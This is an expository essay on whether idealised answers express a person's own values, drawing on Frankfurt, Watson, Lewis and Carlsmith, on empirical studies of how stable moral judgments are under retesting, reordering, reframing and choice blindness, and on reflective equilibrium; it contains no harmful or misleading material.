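# Whether idealised answers still express a person's own values

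## Stated values, endorsed values and idealised answers

An idealised answer is what a person would say they value under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts, having resolved the contradictions among their beliefs, or having thought for a very long time. Philosophers use such answers in theories of well-being, reasons for action and the nature of value, and people often appeal to them in ordinary advice. It is hard to say when an idealised answer still expresses the person's own values, because a better-informed version of someone might pursue the same things more competently or might care about different things.

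Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible, and the marriage would be unhappy. Suppose a friend who sees this tells her, "If you knew more, you would want something else." The friend may well be right, but the remark can be true whether or not it reflects the woman's own values. If she wants the marriage because she expects it to make her happy, the friend is relying on her values and correcting a mistake about how to satisfy them. If she wants to spend her life with this man in particular, happy or not, then the wiser woman who would leave him has different priorities, and the friend has substituted those for hers.

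A stated value is what a person says they value or prefer when asked. An endorsed value is one the person stands behind on reflection now, rather than one they merely feel or report. A counterfactual answer describes what the person would want or choose in a situation they are not in. An idealised answer is a counterfactual answer about improved conditions, and the idealisation procedure is the specified process that leads from the actual person to those conditions. Calling an idealised answer faithful means claiming that it still expresses the person's present endorsed values, and whoever makes that claim should name the standard they are using.

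### Three gaps

People sometimes sincerely say things they do not endorse. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong. This person may still call divorce wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. The condemnation comes from habit rather than present judgement. Watson also points out that people may call something worthwhile only while they strongly desire it, and regret this when they are calmer. Michael Smith makes a related distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. Anyone who knows the rules of etiquette can recognise that a letter written in the third person should get a reply in the third person, but to embrace that norm, one must also want to write one's letters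 that way.

People can also endorse a value without expressing it. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on how tiredness, illness, apathy, despair and many other conditions can take away people's motivation to seek what they still believe to be good. A depressed person's lack of interest in a friendship is therefore poor evidence that they have stopped valuing it.

One can also correctly predict what someone would want in a hypothetical situation without learning anything about what they value in their actual one. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel the desire for the drug but does not want to take it, and he may arrange things beforehand so that he could not satisfy the desire. He could truthfully say "If I had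 the craving, I would want the drug", but this does not show that he now values taking it.

The remaining gap, between the present self and an improved one, exists only if someone claims that the improved self's situation is a better one to judge from. *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a man called Denny who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano with the money. He already has the facts, but if he pictured those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Anyone who prefers the answer he would give then has judged that state of mind more trustworthy. Vividness alone cannot be the reason, since the physician's craving would be vivid too.

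### What it takes to endorse a value

Frankfurt's account of free will is a common starting point for explaining which of a person's desires are really theirs. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or be rid of a desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He holds that nobody counts as a person without such volitions.

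Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who share the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to prevail, but it doesn't. By siding with that desire, he has made it more truly his own and withdrawn himself from the other, so he can intelligibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, and may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but doesn't care which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. All three behave the same way, but on Frankfurt's account only the willing addict endorses the behaviour.

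David Lewis made a similar idea the basis of a theory of value in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a paper he first presented in 1989. He starts from the schema that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The schema leaves open what attitude valuing is, who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Lewis proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it. Sobel reports that Lewis's ideal conditions require completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

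The formula is older than Lewis. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces it to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a private Cambridge society in 1897, and identifies Russell as the unnamed opponent whom G. E. Moore attacked in *Principia Ethica* a few years later. Moore objected that a competent speaker can still wonder whether what we desire to desire is good, which would be a silly question if "good" meant "what we desire to desire". Pigden thinks Moore's original argument fails but a revised version succeeds against Lewis's definition. According to Pigden, the definition is appealing because it connects value with motivation. A person who manages to desire what they desire to desire has a motive to promote what they believe to be good.

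Moore's objection concerns the meaning of "good". It does not affect the more modest claim that a person who values something desires to desire it, which is the claim that matters for the study of endorsement. Frankfurt's physician poses a problem for this claim because he desires to desire the drug but does not value taking it. A defender could reply that he wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, whereas valuing involves wanting a desire for its own sake. Or the defender could borrow Frankfurt's notion of a volition and require that the person want the desire to prevail.

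Neither repair explains why the higher-order desire should outrank the lower one, since both are desires. Watson objected to Frankfurt that adding second-order volitions to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could be as indifferent to which of their second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to which first-order desire wins. Lewis's formula is open to the same objection. Sobel notes that Smith later raised it against Humean theories in general, which derive reasons for action from desires. Smith argued that such theories have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger.

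Frankfurt had anticipated part of this. He wrote that nothing prevents a person from forming desires of a third and fourth order except common sense and perhaps fatigue. He answered that a person who identifies decisively with a desire has thereby decided that no further question remains. For example, if a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, and someone asks whether he also wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question does not arise. Watson thought this reply was either lame or self-defeating. He argued that refusing to form desires of a higher order does not explain what is special about the order at which the person stopped. And if decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

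Watson himself proposes that a person's values are the principles and ends they would, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, put forward as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People deliberating usually ask what is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires they would like to be moved by, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. In his example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She wants the urge to have no effect because she sees no value at all in the act.

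This seems to better explain why the wish to be rid of a desire matters. A higher-order desire is usually a good sign of endorsement, but the endorsement itself is the underlying judgement. The drawback is that even finding out what someone endorses now takes a small idealisation, because a cool and non-self-deceptive moment is already a modestly improved condition. Full information is a much larger idealisation than an evening of calm reflection, but there is no sharp border between them.

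### Three people who would change their minds

Carlsmith's essay lists eight people whose idealised attitudes differ from their actual ones, and three of them are especially useful.

Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. His ends would not have to change, because he wanted to make a conscious animal happy and taking Doggo to the park could not do that. Similarly, in a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man drinks petrol because he believes it is gin.

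Cindy is an average utilitarian, so she thinks the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, and she acts accordingly. If she learned more about the counterintuitive implications of this theory, she would switch to maximising the total. For example, if ten people are in torment, each with a well-being of −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average from −100 to −95. Her theory therefore implies that adding them is an improvement, even though it only puts more people in misery and lowers the total from −1,000 to −1,900.

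Cindy has noticed something her theory always implied, without learning anything new about the world. Whether her values have changed depends on what they were before. If she cared about the average for its own sake, she has replaced one final end with another. If the theory was her attempt to describe a broader concern for how people's lives go, she has corrected the description. Carlsmith does not say which is the case, and a real person in Cindy's position might not be able to tell.

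Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not feel it. These two attitudes conflict even though she has no false belief and has overlooked no implication. Idealisation resolves the conflict in favour of the wish and removes the desire. Carlsmith asks why the wish should prevail, when both are just desires. Watson's distinction between wanting something and valuing it may help answer this. He describes a squash player who, while suffering a humiliating defeat, wants to smash the opponent's face with the racquet but places no value on doing so. If Harriet is like the squash player, the sadistic desire was never among her endorsed values, and she loses nothing she values when it goes. But if she half believes that her co-worker deserves to suffer, removing the desire decides a question about her values that she has not yet settled.

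Carlsmith thinks Alfred's is basically the only one of the eight cases that involves a straightforward mistake about means. The others require an idealisation procedure to resolve conflicts, or to discard an apparently final value because of where it came from. Carlsmith wonders whether the idea of idealised values owes too much of its appeal to people thinking of errors like Alfred's. The suspicion is fair, because telling Alfred that he is wrong about his dog takes very little theory, while deciding which half of Harriet represents who she really is takes a good deal.

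### Three standards of faithfulness

Whether an idealised answer is faithful depends on what has to stay the same between the person and their idealised version. There are at least three possible standards: preservation, ratification and authorisation. These are working labels, not settled terms in the literature.

Under preservation, the idealised person must have the same final ends as the actual one, and only their beliefs may improve. Alfred's case meets this easily. The standard is strict and clear, but it can be applied only if the person's final ends can be identified before the idealising starts. Carlsmith contrasts human beings with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design. One could give the robot any amount of knowledge and check that the slot's contents had stayed the same. Human values have no such slot and are mixed up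 with beliefs, habits and ways of reasoning.

Ratification allows final ends to change, provided that the present person would accept the change on seeing the reasons for it. Harriet's case passes, since she already wants the change. On Watson's account, such acceptance is possible without preservation because people can disown some of their ends from the standpoint of others that they keep, though never all of them at once. Later approval by the changed person is worth much less because, as Carlsmith observes, a victim of brainwashing may well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. A change that the earlier self would not accept as a correction is usually called value drift.

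Authorisation depends on the procedure rather than the change. An answer is faithful if it results from a procedure that the person now endorses, whether or not they could follow the reasons that led to it. People already treat arbitration this way when they agree to be bound by a decision before they know what it is. An answer can therefore be faithful even if it is far beyond the person's present understanding. Authorisation is also the riskiest standard, since people endorse procedures without knowing what answers they will produce.

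Cindy's case shows how a change in values can meet one standard and fail others. Suppose that average well-being really was her final end, and that she also endorses a rule of settling ethical questions by general principle and giving no weight to gut reactions about far-fetched populations. Her move to total utilitarianism then fails preservation, because she has lost a final end. It passes ratification, because she accepts the change when she sees the example of the tormented population. It fails authorisation, because she was moved by exactly the kind of example her own rule excludes.

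Under a different rule, a result could have authorisation but lack ratification. Suppose Cindy endorses a method that puts simplicity above almost everything, and following it to the end would have her give up her special concern for her own children. That result has authorisation because she endorses the method, but if she saw it in advance, she might refuse it and count the loss as evidence against the method. Carlsmith thinks people are entitled to respond like this. Ratification is probably the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean when they call a changed value still their own, but it extends only as far as the present person can follow the reasons.

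### What an idealised answer is for

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the answer is used for. Some philosophers use idealised answers to define what is good for a person. Sobel defends the view that a person's informed desires make things good for them, rather than merely tracking a goodness that was already there. Sobel's example is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after tasting it. That informed desire can make pineapple good for them, but it does not follow that they value pineapple now. So an idealised answer could be correct about what is good for someone without expressing anything they now endorse.

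Others treat the idealised answer as evidence of what is good. Sobel remarks, in another context, that visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. Nobody supposes that the locals' opinion makes the food good. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay wrote that what an idealised version of oneself would judge good is a useful heuristic, particularly for people too busy fending off catastrophe to work out what is good directly, but that it does not work as a definition.

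An idealised answer can also guide a person's decision without defining what they value. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen, partly because it is not much cleverer than he is and so he knows what he is dealing with. Idealised selves then serve as "candidate advisors", and the actual person still chooses which ones to heed. This fits the essay's larger argument that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become.

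The idealisation procedure has to meet a very different standard for each of these uses. If it defines what is valuable for a person, it must be complete and give a determinate result, because that result is the truth about what is valuable for them. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can specify such a procedure. If the proposal is ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? If the procedure is used as evidence, it only has to be reliable enough to improve on a direct guess. If it is used to make a decision, it only has to be a source of advice that the person has reason to prefer to the alternatives. The woman with the high-school sweetheart could put off the wedding because of her friend's remark, and find out more about the man, without accepting that a fully informed version of herself determines what she values.

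## How steady stated values are when the question changes

An idealised answer can preserve a person's final ends only if the person has definite ends to preserve. People mostly learn about ends by asking others or themselves. If someone's answer changes when the question is repeated, reworded or moved within a list, there are two possible explanations. The person may have a settled value, with the answers as noisy evidence of it, much as a bathroom scale may show a slightly different weight each time. Better questioning would then reveal what an idealised answer has to be faithful to. Or the person may have no settled value and work out an answer on each occasion from whatever comes to mind, in which case there may be nothing definite on that subject for an idealised answer to be faithful to.

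Much of the evidence concerns sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. People tend to judge pushing more harshly than switching. Philosophers use their judgments about such cases to test moral theories, so it matters to them whether those judgments stay the same from one week to the next.

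### Asking the same question twice

The simplest test is to ask again without telling people anything new. In one test, 288 adults, nearly all of them British, read six dilemmas and rated on a seven-point scale whether the main character should sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later they rated the same six again, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious. On average, 49% of the ratings of a dilemma changed, typically by about two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, so the participant now favoured the opposite action. More than half of the participants switched sides in this way on at least one dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

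It is reasonable to change an answer after thinking of a good reason. To see whether this had happened, the researchers invited the same people back for a third round, which 241 of them completed properly. A change made for a reason should usually last, but the odds of a reversal were about five times as high when a participant had already reversed that judgment once. When asked directly, 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

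Some of the remaining reversals may still reflect what the person thinks. Someone who finds a dilemma almost evenly balanced could rate it 3 one week and 5 the next, and both answers would fairly express that view. They would also be likely to switch again in the third round. But close calls can't explain all of the reversals, because the average reversal covered more than three and a half points on a scale from 1 to 7.

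The instability extends beyond trolley dilemmas, which were designed to set moral concerns against each other. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about these dilemmas with judgments about items from two questionnaires on morality in general. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable on three different measures, and again reasons could not easily explain the changes.

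### Why retesting sets the baseline

These retest figures matter for any claim that reflection changes people's values. Suppose a researcher asks a hundred people about a dilemma, has them reflect on it for an hour, asks again, and finds that 20 have reversed their judgment. If 14 in a hundred reverse after a week without being asked to reflect, the reflection may account for only six of the 20. The researcher needs a second group that answers the same question twice, over the same interval, without the reflection. The difference between the two groups' reversal rates is the best estimate of the reflection's effect.

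Even with such a control group, the researcher can't tell which six people changed because they reflected. The difference of six may also misstate how much influence reflection had, because reflection could steady some people who would otherwise have wavered while changing the minds of others. The researcher can learn more from the direction of the changes. Random wavering moves people in both directions, so it has little effect on the average unless the researcher has selected people with extreme answers, who tend to drift back towards the middle. If nearly all of the 20 moved the same way, something more than wavering was probably involved.

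Suppose someone's ratings of a case vary by two points from week to week, and their idealised rating differs from this week's by two points. That difference is no evidence that idealisation has changed their values. Agreement with this week's rating would also prove little, since the idealised rating might still have differed from last week's.

A single answer can't show how steady a person's stated values are. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* raises this problem for AI ethics, where developers use surveys to model people's moral preferences and then use the model to constrain an AI system's goals. These surveys almost always question each person only once, so developers can't tell a passing answer from a lasting conviction.

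### Changing the order and the wording

Answers given a week apart may differ because moods or circumstances have changed. Experiments on order and wording remove that explanation by varying only how the question is put. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran such an experiment on people who might be expected to know their own minds about moral dilemmas. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

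Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad". One was the switch case, and the other was either the push case or a case in which pulling a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. On average, participants rated the switch case 3.2, on the good side of neutral, when they saw it first and 4.2, on the bad side, when they saw it second. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch case came first, 24% rated it the same as the push case, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

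The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. Neither the 40% who reported already having a stable opinion on the trolley problem nor the 20% who claimed expertise on it were less affected. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

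Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect for at least 15 seconds before answering, and to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, against 49 for the rest, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers imagine much longer reflection in an idealisation procedure, so the experiment can't show that long reflection would also fail to remove the effect. The result for specialists is more troubling, since many of them had presumably been thinking about such cases for years.

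The order effect may be a kind of learning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that throwing the switch also kills a man. If so, people who started with the switch case should notice the similarity when they reach the push case, and the two groups should treat the cases alike about equally often. They didn't, but participants rated the cases one at a time, so anyone who came to see the first case differently had already rated it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the groups would have converged if everyone had reconsidered both answers together. If they would still have differed, their views would be path dependent, meaning that the outcome of reflection depends on the order in which people meet the facts, arguments or experiences.

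The effect of wording was larger still. Participants read that a disease would kill 800 people unless the authorities chose one of two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version described the same programmes by how many people would die. Every participant also read an equivalent story about a nuclear accident in the other wording, and the order of the stories was random. Among philosophers answering their first question of this type, 32% chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people and 79% chose it when the wording was about people dying. The corresponding figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

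Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that this pattern may be reasonable. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. The safe programme would then really be better under the first description. But if this explained the pattern, the wording should have had the same effect on both questions, and it had less effect on the second, which people answered after one with the opposite wording. The specialists also probably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact.

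The figures for first answers compare different people, so they don't show how many individuals would change their answer with the wording, but they do set limits on that number. If 79% of philosophers choose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other, at least 47% would change their answer. The share could be as high as 89%, because people may switch in both directions. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers also need to test the same people under both wordings, and they did so for four types of framing effect.

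The results for philosophers are hard to dismiss as a fluke. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found similar order effects in an earlier study, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed them. The evidence that order affects philosophers' general principles is more mixed. In the earlier study, the order of the cases seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In one order 62% accepted it, and in the other 46%. The later experiment found almost no difference (62% and 59%), but philosophers who had read the trapdoor case did answer a question about face-to-face harm differently from those who had read the push case.

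### Defending an answer one did not give

Participants in all these experiments knew what they had answered, but in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers and asked them to explain the reversed versions. Failing to notice such a reversal is called choice blindness. The researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

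The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to a patch of glue there, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that the government should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and discuss three answers, two of which had been reversed.

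Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. They were better at catching reversals of strong opinions, but still missed 31% when the original rating was at the very end of the scale. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

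Participants who failed to notice the change may still have had an opinion. People have little reason to suspect that the text on a sheet of paper has changed, and the experimenter also read the false position back to them as theirs. Some may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. The explanations they then gave are harder to account for. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of these explanations, and they agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

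Hall and colleagues suggest that moral opinions may be more flexible than people suppose, and that this may not be entirely bad when the issues are as complicated as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. They also considered two ways of discounting the result. If an attitude isn't real when its owner will defend the opposite a few minutes later, then about half of the participants had no real attitude on some of the most prominent moral issues in Sweden. If the scale failed to capture what people truly thought, then a great many other surveys are in doubt too, because they often treat much smaller differences as meaningful.

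A more modest interpretation is that the participants argued for positions without endorsing them, since a thoughtful person can often see the case for both sides. If so, they should have returned to their original answers after the conversation. Hall and colleagues couldn't check this because they explained the trick at the end of the session.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment twice in Sweden, mostly with students, first with 140 participants and then with 232. A tablet moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale, and the researchers waited a week before explaining this. Some participants only confirmed the displayed answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once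 more after about a week. The researchers also tracked two answers they had not altered, as a baseline for how much answers change on retesting.

| Share of answers on the opposite side of the scale from the original | Reversal accepted | Reversal corrected | Answer left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
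| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The comparison between 41% and 12% makes the lasting effect look bigger than it was. Participants tended to accept reversals of answers they had been less sure of. Those answers were also generally milder, and a mild opinion doesn't have to move far to end up on the other side of the scale. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, whether or not the participant corrected them, with all the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. After a week, about 26% of the altered answers in the first experiment were on the opposite side, against 12% of the unaltered ones. In the second experiment the figures were about 27% and 17%. The false feedback therefore lastingly reversed roughly one in ten of the altered answers, beyond those that would have reversed anyway.

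That is still a notable effect for a trick that gave participants no new information about the issues. Among participants who accepted a reversal, those who had to give reasons shifted their ratings more than those who only confirmed the answer, by about ten points on a 100-point scale a few minutes later. This should worry anyone who wants to idealise people's values by having them think harder about their answers, because explaining an answer can make people more committed to it even if they didn't originally give it.

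Some answers were harder to change. Strandberg and colleagues found that participants were more confident of the answers they corrected than of those they accepted, with average ratings of 77 and 58 out of 100 in the second experiment. People who did well on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more reversals, but people more involved in politics did not. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, another survey of political attitudes, 118 participants corrected 58% of the altered answers. Noticing a reversal is therefore some evidence that a person holds a view firmly, but missing one is weaker evidence that they don't, because they may just have a poor memory or trust the questionnaire.

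### Imagined choices and real ones

When people answer hypothetical questions, they do not always accurately predict what they would really choose. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. The usual example is someone who says they would pay more for something than they will actually pay.

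Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, looked for a similar difference in moral choices. Students came one at a time to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was attached to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never gave a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

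Before this, all the students had read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim to save more. With each extra point of approval on the five-point scale, the odds that a student would say they would press the button in the imagined mouse experiment roughly doubled. In the real experiment, the odds of pressing it rose by only about a third, which could easily have been chance. But students who approved of such sacrifices felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

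The contrast between 34% and 16% is less sharp than it looks, partly because the figures come from different students, so nobody's prediction was compared with their own behaviour. So few students declined to press the real button that there was little variation to predict. On average, the students thought it slightly more likely than not that there would be no shock, although most still felt very uncomfortable. Thinking an act appropriate is also different from being prepared to do it. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse study was not the first comparison of its kind, and that it replaced the usual victims with mice and the usual harm with an electric shock.

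*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* cites an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. The real choice does not always show what someone values, because a person may act on temptation or freeze with only 20 seconds to decide. Watson's cool and non-self-deceptive moment is easier to reach when the choice is hypothetical. But some features of a situation are hard to appreciate from a written description. Which choice better reflects the person's values depends on whether they would regard the pressure of the real situation as a distraction or as something they had failed to imagine.

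A later experiment with human victims found a closer connection between words and behaviour. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants chose whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. The potential victims were working with the experimenters. An earlier version of the research, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, had 438 participants and involved minor but real physical harm. People's answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices in the experiment.

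Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third decided differently the second time. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the harm fairly among the three people. Someone who had just shocked one person might now think it was the others' turn. The first round had changed the situation, so opposite decisions could express the same concern for fairness. A researcher who counted only the decisions would have found a very high rate of reversal compared with retests of imaginary dilemmas, and would have mistaken this steady value for an unsteady one.

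### Whether people have preferences before anyone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of reporting one they already have. Their best-known evidence is that many people would rather play a bet with a high chance of a modest prize than one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If so, it may be pointless to ask which bet these people really prefer, since both answers are theirs and no neutral way of asking could settle it.

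Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found the same pattern in sacrificial dilemmas. In six studies with 719 participants in total, which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on the task researchers used to elicit the judgment. Passing moods explain these reversals less easily than they explain an ordinary change of mind, because the reversals vary systematically with the method of asking.

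Defenders of stable values can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. Psychologists who follow Shalom Schwartz study broad values such as security, achievement and concern for others, which are supposed to guide people across many situations. A person could hold such values for decades and still be unsure what they imply about a trolley problem. Strandberg and colleagues mention a large study of political attitudes in which party affiliation held steady for almost four decades, and only a minority of people's views on particular issues fluctuated.

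The reply is plausible, but Rehren's comparison shows that making a question more general is not enough to make the answers steadier, since people were about as likely to waver over general moral statements as over dilemmas. Scores that average several answers have a better chance of being stable. If the answers partly reflect the same underlying value, averaging will tend to cancel out the passing influences on each. The evidence for this is mixed. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire averages several answers into a score for each of five broad moral concerns, including harm and fairness. Retest correlations for these scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one sample but from 0.46 to 0.75 in another, which is not clearly better than the dilemmas.

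The two views can also both be right about different things. Someone may have a lasting concern for other people's welfare and a lasting reluctance to use them as means, but no settled view about how to weigh the two. A trolley question then makes them decide on the spot, and order and wording can influence the result. They construct their answer from values they already had. This would explain why people waver over some cases and not others, and why those who are confident of an answer are harder to fool about it.

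On this view, how much an idealised answer has to preserve varies from one subject to another. A philosopher might treat the push and switch cases alike when she meets them in one order and differently when the order is reversed. She then has no view about how they compare, so an idealised version of her that treats them alike hasn't abandoned one. That version could still be unfaithful to her in another way, for instance by no longer caring about the person on the side track.

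## Reflective equilibrium and how far it may move from its starting point

Someone who has lasting values but no settled view about how to weigh them can try to work one out. The best-known way is to aim for reflective equilibrium, a state in which their judgments and principles agree because they have adjusted each to the other. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

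An answer in reflective equilibrium seems likely to be the person's own, because the method starts from what they already think. But they can revise any of those views, and how far they may move from them depends on which version of the method they follow.

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium in the 1950s, before it had that name, when he asked what justifies the rules of logic. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) quotes his answer that we give up a rule when it would commit us to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule we don't want to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous because agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

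### From judgments to principles and back

Rawls starts from what he calls considered judgments, which a person makes with confidence while reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. These conditions resemble Watson's cool and non-self-deceptive moment, so a person's considered judgments are roughly their endorsed values on the subject. They can be about particular cases ("what he did was wrong because it hurt her") or quite general ("one ought to keep one's promises"). *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a university course, also excludes judgments that change over time. People often change their ratings of a dilemma within a week, so that condition would remove many of the judgments philosophers rely on.

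All of these conditions are open to dispute. The handout points out that people may recognise a serious wrong better when outraged than when calm, and that excluding people with a personal stake is unfair to egoists, who think their own stake is what matters. Joseph Raz objected to leaving out hesitant judgments when the aim is to describe a person's whole moral capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who also feels, without much confidence, the appeal of equality and liberty. If only confident judgments count, this person's better values are excluded before reflection begins. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) argues against selecting judgments in advance at all.

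The next step is to look for principles that, applied to the facts, would lead to these judgments. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be. The lie might, for example, hide a friend from an attacker. The person can amend the principle to permit lies that prevent serious harm, or decide that even this lie would be wrong. The person then tests any amended principle against other cases, such as a doctor who lies to spare a patient distress, and these may require another change. The person continues until principles and judgments agree.

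Rawls says that we can choose which side to revise, but he doesn't say how to choose. According to the handout, one could choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most reasonable, or make the change that really is most reasonable. The difference between the last two matters for whose values come out at the end. If people make the changes that seem most reasonable to them, each step expresses their own judgment, whereas making the changes that really are most reasonable may lead to correct conclusions that they would never have drawn themselves.

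### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit their initial judgments and makes only minor changes to those judgments. Rawls described this as smoothing out irregularities. The result is a tidier statement of what the person already thought. It nearly meets the standard of preservation, under which final ends must stay the same, but it also keeps any prejudices the person started with.

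Rawls and most of his followers prefer wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person considers every principle their judgments might plausibly conform to, along with all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and he compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals. A person's wide equilibrium is therefore the set of views they would hold if they completed this process, which no one has done.

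Norman Daniels developed the most influential account of wide reflective equilibrium. In his account, a person brings their judgments and principles into agreement with background theories, which might concern personal identity or the role of morality in society. These theories should give the principles some independent support, so Daniels requires that the judgments supporting the theories differ, at least in part, from those supporting the principles. Suppose someone defends a principle of helping the very badly off by appealing to a theory of free will, but accepts that theory only because it would justify helping the very badly off. The theory then adds no support, because both it and the principle rest on the same conviction.

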